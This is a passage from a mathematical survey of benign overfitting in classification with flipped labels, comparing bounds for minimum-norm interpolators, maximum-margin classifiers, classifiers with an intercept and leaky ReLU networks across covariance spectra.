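At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 this gives 5.6%, while Gaussian noise gives 0.13%. Heavy-tailed data also needs more dimensions to make the vectors nearly perpendicular. The table below shows how the sufficient condition depends on the moments for a flat spectrum, a bounded scale and a fixed η. The last column sets all constants to 1.

| Noise components | Order of d | n = 100 |
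|---|---|---|
| sub-Gaussian | n² | 10,000 |
| four moments | n³ | 1 million |
| three moments | n^(11/3) | 22 million |
| 2.5 moments | n^(13/2) | 10¹³ |

If the noise is sub-Gaussian, the exponential form returns. The excess over η is then at most the exponential of minus a constant times

((1 − 2η)²/‖Σ‖) / (n/tr(Σ) + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)).

This improves Chatterji and Long's exponent by a factor of n and allows uneven spectra.

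### Does the transition at α = 1/2 disappear?

For a power-law spectrum with α below 1, ‖Σ‖ is 1 and tr(Σ) is of order d^(1−α). The bound of Hashimoto and colleagues therefore asks for

‖μ‖⁴ well above d^(1−α)/n.

For correct labels, the 2021 bound of Cao and colleagues requires ‖μ‖⁴ to be well above ‖Σ‖_F²/n, which stops growing with d once α exceeds 1/2. The newer requirement grows with d for all α below 1. The table compares the two for 20 examples and omits their shared condition that ‖μ‖ be well above 1.

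| | α = 1/4 | α = 1/2 | α = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (tr(Σ)/n)^(1/4), d = 10⁶ | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| (tr(Σ)/n)^(1/4), d = 10¹² | 90 | 18 | 3.8 |
| (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4), d = 10⁶ | 3.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| (‖Σ‖_F²/n)^(1/4), d = 10¹² | 18 | 1.1 | 0.60 |

The difference comes from a single step. To bound the noise in the classifier's output, Hashimoto and colleagues use

wᵀΣw ≤ ‖w‖²·‖Σ‖,

which holds for every w but is close to an equality only if w lies mostly along the noisiest directions. The noise part of w does not. It is roughly a signed sum of training noise, Qᵀy, whose squared length is about n·tr(Σ), so the inequality allows the output noise to be as large as n·tr(Σ)·‖Σ‖. The actual average of (Qᵀy)ᵀΣ(Qᵀy) is n‖Σ‖_F². For α = 1/2 and a million dimensions, the two differ by a factor of about 140.

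So the disappearance comes from the proof, not the data. This is certain for correct labels, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues covers the same sub-Gaussian model and has the lower threshold. Hashimoto and colleagues trace the discrepancy to this step and note that they could have followed the earlier argument instead. They add that their expression ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ) might sometimes be much smaller than the corresponding part of the older bound, ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖². But their own trace conditions rule that out, because ‖Σ‖_F² never exceeds ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ), and neither does n‖Σ‖² when the trace is above n‖Σ‖.

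Heavy tails are not the cause either, because the average of the quadratic form depends only on the covariance, not on higher moments. A full proof for heavy-tailed noise would still have to control the interpolator's corrections for overlaps.

### Flipped labels with the Frobenius norm restored

A theorem published in March 2025 keeps the Frobenius norm when labels are wrong. Tsigler and colleagues bound the ratio of signal to noise in the output of the ridge solution, including the minimum-norm interpolator, in terms of N, B and V from the previous section. For correct labels the ratio is of order N/(√V + √B). If η is below a small constant and N is large enough compared with √(B/n), then with high probability the ratio for flipped labels is at least a constant times

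N / ((1 + σN)·√V + √B), where σ = 1/√(ln((3 + 1/η)/2)).

The only new term is σN√V. When no eigenvalue is large relative to the rest, so that k = 0, the inverse square of this bound is of order

σ²·n‖Σ‖_F²/tr(Σ)² + ‖μ‖_Σ²/‖μ‖⁴ + ‖Σ‖_F²/(n‖μ‖⁴).

These three terms match those of Hashimoto and colleagues, except that ‖Σ‖_F² replaces ‖Σ‖·tr(Σ) and the noise along μ replaces the largest eigenvalue. For a power-law spectrum, the last term gives the same threshold as it does with correct labels, so the transition stays at α = 1/2 when some labels are wrong. This also holds for the maximum-margin classifier when every example is a support vector. For sub-Gaussian noise and flipped labels, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that every example is a support vector if the signal is strong enough, the trace exceeds a multiple of (1/η)·max{n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖, n·‖Σ‖_F}, and a condition involving ‖μ‖_Σ holds.

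The bound of Tsigler and colleagues is the weaker of the two when few labels are flipped. If 1% of labels are wrong (η = 0.01), σ is 0.50, whereas the other calculation gives 2√(η(1 − η)), or 0.20. If one label in a million is wrong, σ is still 0.28, whereas the other calculation gives 0.002.

For very strong signals the bound becomes 1/(σ√V), which depends only on the covariance. Since V is the variance from regression, two of the three benign conditions apply again, namely that k*/n and n/R_{k*} both tend to zero. The third condition, that tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ be much smaller than n, is unnecessary here because it protects the signal in regression, and a strong μ does not need that protection. For a power law with α below 1, V tends to zero whenever d grows faster than n, but the convergence is slow if α is close to 1.

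Tsigler and colleagues also show that the interpolator for flipped labels equals a noise vector plus a multiple of the interpolator for correct labels. When the signal is very strong, this multiple is almost as likely to be negative as positive, yet wᵀμ stays positive. They derive this algebraically and leave an intuitive explanation as an open question. Part of the explanation is that the noise vector has a random overlap with μ, which the random part of the multiple cancels almost exactly, leaving wᵀμ at about 1 − 2η. This matches the earlier calculation of s, which gives the output at the class centre but doesn't show how w produces it.

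They could not prove that their bound is sharp when labels are wrong. Their lower bounds on the risk cover only correct labels. They still believe the regimes are real, and the lower bounds of Hashimoto and colleagues support this for nearly flat spectra. For uneven spectra, none of these papers shows that the floor has to be as high as σ√V suggests.

A larger ridge penalty lowers V and so raises the limit 1/(σ√V), which suggests that a penalty can help a lot when labels are wrong and the signal is strong. The effect is easy to calculate for flat spectra. In the table at the start of this section, with 20% of the labels flipped and ‖μ‖ = 10, the interpolator errs 2.3% of the time. The averaging classifier has a signal-to-noise ratio of almost 9 on the same data and almost never errs. Because it does not fit the wrong labels, they only multiply its signal by 1 − 2η.

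### When d is only a multiple of n

The floor for a flat spectrum vanishes only if d grows faster than n. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, had already shown that the maximum-margin classifier fails otherwise. They take flat Gaussian noise with variance 1, a fixed ratio d/n above 1, and a signal of at least order √(ln n). With high probability:

- If all labels are correct, the error tends to zero at least as fast as some power of 1/n.
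- If a fixed share η of the labels is wrong, the error against the true class stays above a positive constant for every n. The constant is the smaller of Φ(−2) and (ηn/(cd))·exp(−cd/(ηn)).
- If gradient descent with a small enough step size stops at the right time, within the first n steps, the error tends to zero even with wrong labels.

For the minimum-norm interpolator, the limiting error with a very strong signal is

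Φ(−(1 − 2η)·√((d/n − 1)/(4η(1 − η)))),

and its exponent has the same order, d/(ηn), when η is small. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the error is 9% at d = 2n and 0.4% at d = 5n. With 40% wrong, getting it down to 2.3% takes d = 97n. This may be why Wen and colleagues saw harmful overfitting throughout their simulations at a flip rate of 0.4, even though theory promises benign overfitting once d is much larger than n.

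Wen and colleagues wanted to explain why networks behaved differently on two image collections. A ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, kept its validation performance while it fitted all of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which is known to contain many wrong or ambiguous labels, a larger ResNet got worse on validation data when training continued well past the usual stopping point. When they replaced a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones, validation accuracy also rose and then fell. Widening the network left the best accuracy reached during training unchanged but improved the final accuracy, as the linear theory predicts for a larger d/n. The networks are not linear, so the agreement is only qualitative.

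### Classifiers with an intercept

In practice, linear classifiers usually add a constant b, the intercept, to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, November 2025) extended the results of Hashimoto and colleagues to this case. Adding an intercept is equivalent to adding a feature that equals 1 for every example. All noise vectors then share a coordinate, which adds 1 to every inner product between them and makes them harder to keep nearly perpendicular.

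If the scale g is bounded and E[g⁻⁴] is finite, Kondo also requires tr(Σ) to exceed a multiple of n²/η with flipped labels, or of n² with correct ones. This extra condition is unnecessary when the labels are correct and the signal is very strong. For a flat spectrum, the existing conditions already imply it, so the threshold (d/n)^(1/4) does not change.

For uneven spectra, the new n² condition can be stricter than the existing noise condition, which with four moments requires tr(Σ) to exceed a multiple of n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖_F/η. For a power-law spectrum, the new condition is stricter when α is above 1/3. At α = 3/4, it raises the required dimension from order n⁶ to order n⁸.

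Kondo points out that the conditions are only sufficient and that the extra factors may come from the method of proof, so little can be concluded from these exponents. The condition also depends on the units. Multiplying all features by 10 multiplies the trace by 100 but leaves the constant feature at 1, so a change of units can always satisfy the condition. The intercept is then penalised more heavily relative to the other weights, and the classifier hardly uses it.

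### From linear classifiers to leaky ReLU networks

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, extended the analysis to a simple neural network with one hidden layer of units that compute max(γz, z) for some γ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the weights into that layer. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent drives the network towards a solution that meets the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for maximising the margin, though it need not have the widest possible margin.

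Their argument applies when whole examples, and not just their noise, are nearly perpendicular. The smallest squared length must exceed a large multiple of n times the largest inner product between two different examples. The network's decision boundary is then exactly linear, for any width and any starting point. It is perpendicular to a positively weighted average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is about 1 for the linear maximum-margin classifier and at most about 1/γ² for the network.

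Flipped labels do limited damage to such an average, because a minority of examples with bounded weights cannot outweigh the rest. The theorem allows flip rates up to 0.49 for the linear classifier and 0.49γ² for the network, so γ = 1/2 allows about 12%. In the two-cluster model the inner products contain ‖μ‖², so the examples are nearly perpendicular only if n‖μ‖² is much smaller than tr(Σ). The theorem therefore applies only to signals weaker than the strength at which the change occurs. Above that strength, mislabelled examples would carry much larger weights than the others. In the cost calculation, the ratio of the weights is (1 + s)/(1 − s), which approaches 4 when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

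The spectral conditions depend on the data model. For a single cloud in which the noisiest coordinate decides the label, Frei and colleagues require

tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖_F ≥ C·n·ln(n),

at a fixed confidence level. If Σ′ is Σ without its largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ′‖_F²/‖Σ′‖² also has to exceed a multiple of ln n. The excess over η is then at most of order ‖Σ′‖_F/λ₁, up to a logarithm. The two demands pull against each other, since a larger λ₁ strengthens the signal but also raises ‖Σ‖_F. With λ₁ = d^ρ and all other eigenvalues equal to 1, both hold if ρ is between 1/2 and 1 and d exceeds n^(1/(1−ρ)) by a logarithmic factor. Muthukumar and colleagues needed λ₁ to be well above √(d/n) for the same kind of spectrum, while this bound needs it well above √d, so it gains nothing from more data.

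For K clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, noise of total variance d and bounded sub-Gaussian components, the excess is at most

exp(−n·‖μ‖⁴/(C·K²·d)),

where ‖μ‖ is now the length of the shortest centre. The dimension has to exceed a multiple of n² ln n and of n times the squared length of the longest centre. Frei and colleagues say that a small change to the proof covers two opposite clusters.

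They also trained a network with 512 hidden units on two opposite clusters in 800 dimensions, with 15% of the labels flipped. With 100 examples, it fitted every training label and reached 85% accuracy on new labels, the best possible. With 8,000 examples, ten times the number of dimensions, it could still fit every wrong label because it is not linear, but its accuracy on new labels was below 85%.
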